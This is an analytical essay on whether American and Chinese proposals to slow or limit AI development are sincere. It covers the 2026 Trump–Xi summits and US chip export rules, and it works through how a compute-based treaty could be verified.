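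The slowdown Amodei proposed was also never an American government offer, so Beijing could not have made a deal with Washington by accepting it. On 14 September Trump dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

Qi's experts got around this difficulty by arguing that both the companies that wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were trying to contain China. An accusation that applies whether Americans slow down or speed up cannot help anyone tell a sincere proposal from an insincere one. Trump's claim that only China was happy about the warnings over AI had a similar problem, because Chinese state newspapers were attacking the most prominent of those warnings the same week.

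David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said China had "already rejected" a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Chinese critics could have made the same claim about Washington. Neither government had publicly offered the other a slowdown that it could accept or refuse.

### What Americans see in Chinese proposals

On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, summarise the plan as international cooperation, shared technology and common rules. By July 2026 China had AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026). As described, none of this includes a proposal that anyone stop building AI, so it cannot be an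 insincere offer to stop. It may be an attempt to gain influence over the rules, as Dodge and Hochberg think.

Michaela Dodge, who studies security policy in Washington, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded chip companies, argue that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains by slowing everyone else.

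A country that is behind can sincerely want a halt, so the case that a Chinese offer would be insincere depends on the prediction that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg support that prediction with German violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet conduct in the Cold War and China's record on trade agreements. These precedents are reasons to insist on verification, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do with an AI treaty, since none of them has signed or broken one. According to a disclosure in the paper, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that includes the account of the Chinese plan, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

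McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia, thinks Beijing distrusts arms control. Chinese military strategists describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some think Soviet concessions to Washington helped to bring the Soviet Union down. McGuire expects China to avoid any limit that would stop it catching up, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect it to seek limits and break them. China's hostility to the slowdown call fits McGuire's account better, though China might still sign an agreement on different terms.

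His main evidence is the official AI dialogue of 2024. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Those complaints show what Beijing cared about most, but a government that wanted a safety agreement might also have asked for chips in return. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry and internet regulator played supporting roles, and that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. In July 2026 Quartz reported that China wanted the next round to be technical rather than political, a claim Washington could judge by whom Beijing sent.

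### Would pressure make China more willing?

McGuire wants a dialogue confined to safety, with chip controls off the agenda, alongside a campaign of "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms have. If the gap kept growing, Chinese leaders might come to fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own in exchange for even modest limits on America's. They would also be more likely to comply, because they would expect the United States to catch any violations.

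The missile talks of the 1980s give some support to the idea that military strength can bring a rival to accept limits, since Gorbachev traded away the SS-20s only after the Pershing II had arrived in Europe. The Baruch Plan gives it less support, because Stalin did not accept limits even when only the United States had the bomb.

Pressure on Beijing might also make Washington less willing to accept limits. McGuire's plan needs the United States to accept some after it has pulled further ahead, when it would have more to give up. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). In September, Trump drew the opposite conclusion, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." If Beijing believes Trump, it has little reason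 to expect American restraint in return for giving way under pressure.

Supporters of engagement doubt that the two governments need to settle these questions before cooperating. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should proceed alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach China. She would start with sharing cybersecurity practices and keeping AI from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that each country reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does.

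The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development.

Most of these measures would be useful even between governments that distrust each other completely, so they are weak evidence of whether either government would accept a pause. They could still matter if both governments come to fear the technology more than losing the race. Xi warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI. If he meant it, China may prefer a mutual halt to winning the race, as in a stag hunt.

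### A ban that would have bound almost nobody

An earlier Chinese proposal shows how a government can sincerely offer to give up almost nothing. In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper listed five features that such a weapon would have:

- it is lethal;
- no human takes part at any stage of its task;
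- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of the target or the situation;
- it learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

Critics objected that few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off. The ban would not have covered a drone that chose its own targets but had a stop button.

China had good reason to want this ban carried out as stated, because it would have restricted little that China's own army was likely to use. The offer was therefore probably sincere by the definition used for other offers, but it was a weak limit. Other governments could have tested the offer by accepting the ban and asking China to drop the stop-button condition. The United States was badly placed to do this because it opposed any new treaty on the subject.

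### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he answered "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Four days later China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

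*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials had met by 24 September, when Xi was in Washington. At the end of his visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while Beijing called it AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments side by side, and the quoted passages are otherwise nearly identical.

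Trump agreed with Xi to set up an AI safety channel but said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He also said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. If the new rule holds, it will disprove McGuire's prediction in May that the two countries would accept such a rule only for nuclear weapons.

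It is too early to say whether the agreement on human control of military AI is sincere. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention armies. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval covered a month of automated strikes, the rule would restrict armies about as little as China's 2018 ban.

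| Understanding | Who has confirmed it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| May: a dialogue on AI | China; the White House did not at first | Sending officials |
| September: regular talks and an incident channel | Both, in similar words | Telling the other side about serious accidents |
| November: humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Unclear until someone defines "major" and "involved" |

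BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) says the presidents also agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview defines them. That week, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

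### The November chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in America are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

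A Chinese official could reasonably ask what Washington wanted from a safety dialogue if it issued a rule that same week cutting off computing power. Washington could answer that it had never offered to trade chips for safety. McGuire, who ultimately wants a safety agreement, had recommended this combination of talks and pressure. But a government that wanted only to stay ahead would have issued the same rule, so the rule does little to show whether Washington wants an agreement.

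Trump's administration was also divided. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia chips, while Trump put off tougher limits because he did not want to "insult China" before his visit. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that officials in Beijing "don't really know who they can talk to". Beijing therefore had to guess who would decide what happened if it accepted an offer, as Moscow had with Reagan's officials in 1981.

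Relations were still strained by December. Washington warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American export controls, and Beijing accused it of smearing China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires.

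### What inspectors could count

American sceptics say that nobody could check a pause. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," David Sacks said in September. Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors would have no weapon to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. McGuire also says that any agreement would be impossible to verify under present conditions.

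Inspectors could, however, count chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that relies on these constraints. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site.

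A calculation shows why the draft sets its limit on chips so low. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Chips working together | Time needed to reach the training limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

Sixteen hidden chips would take so long to break the limit that they hardly matter, but 1,000 could do it in a month and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors would therefore have to know where nearly all the chips were, including those smuggled before the count began. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men over servers whose buyers had allegedly lied about their destination. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips over the internet.

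These examples show that chips would be hard to track, which is also a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to a treaty. They want to keep advanced chips away from China, and that requires knowing where the chips go. If Washington can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can also check at least part of an agreement. Verifying a treaty would take more than that, because China also makes its own chips.

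Even a perfect count would miss some kinds of cheating. If better methods halved the computing needed to train a given model each year, after three years a training run within the limit could produce a model that once needed eight times as much computing. For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict some research, but a researcher can work out a better method on paper. A laboratory might also make an existing model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, without a large training run.

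Coe and Vaynman's problem applies to data centres too, since an inspector verifying a pause might also learn military secrets. Devices that recorded how heavily the chips were used, without revealing what for, would be a fairer test of whether either government's offer was sincere.

### What a government that was posturing would avoid

So far, both governments have mostly taken steps that a government with no interest in restraint could easily take. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing would accept a fair mutual limit. If 95% of governments that would accept such a limit attend talks, and 90% of those that would not accept one also attend, then seeing Chinese officials attend should raise the estimate only to 41%. The same reasoning applies to Washington. Several other actions would be stronger evidence.

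| Who acts | What it does | Why a government that was posturing would hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Names a limit it would place on American companies if China accepted the same one | Beijing might accept |
| Washington | Offers to ease a chip control in return for a limit it can check | It would give up part of its lead |
| Beijing | Holds back a powerful free model that fails an agreed safety test | It would lose users to competitors abroad |
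| Beijing | Lets outsiders count the chips in one large data centre | It would reveal how far behind or ahead it is |
| Either | Publishes the rule on military decisions, with its terms defined | Its own generals would have to follow it |
| Either | Reports a serious accident of its own through the incident channel | It would embarrass itself and expose a weakness |

A willing government might also refuse some of these. McGuire thinks that easing chip controls would gamble American security on Chinese good will, and someone can hold that view while sincerely wanting a safety agreement. Holding back a free model would be a large sacrifice for China, whose companies are trying to win users worldwide with cheap, open models.

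The incident channel is the easiest test of willingness, because both governments have already agreed to it and neither has to slow down to use it. If half of willing governments would report an embarrassing accident and only a tenth of unwilling ones would, a single report should raise an observer's estimate that the government is willing from 40% to 77%. The report would probably be confidential, though, so the rival government would learn of it but the public would not.
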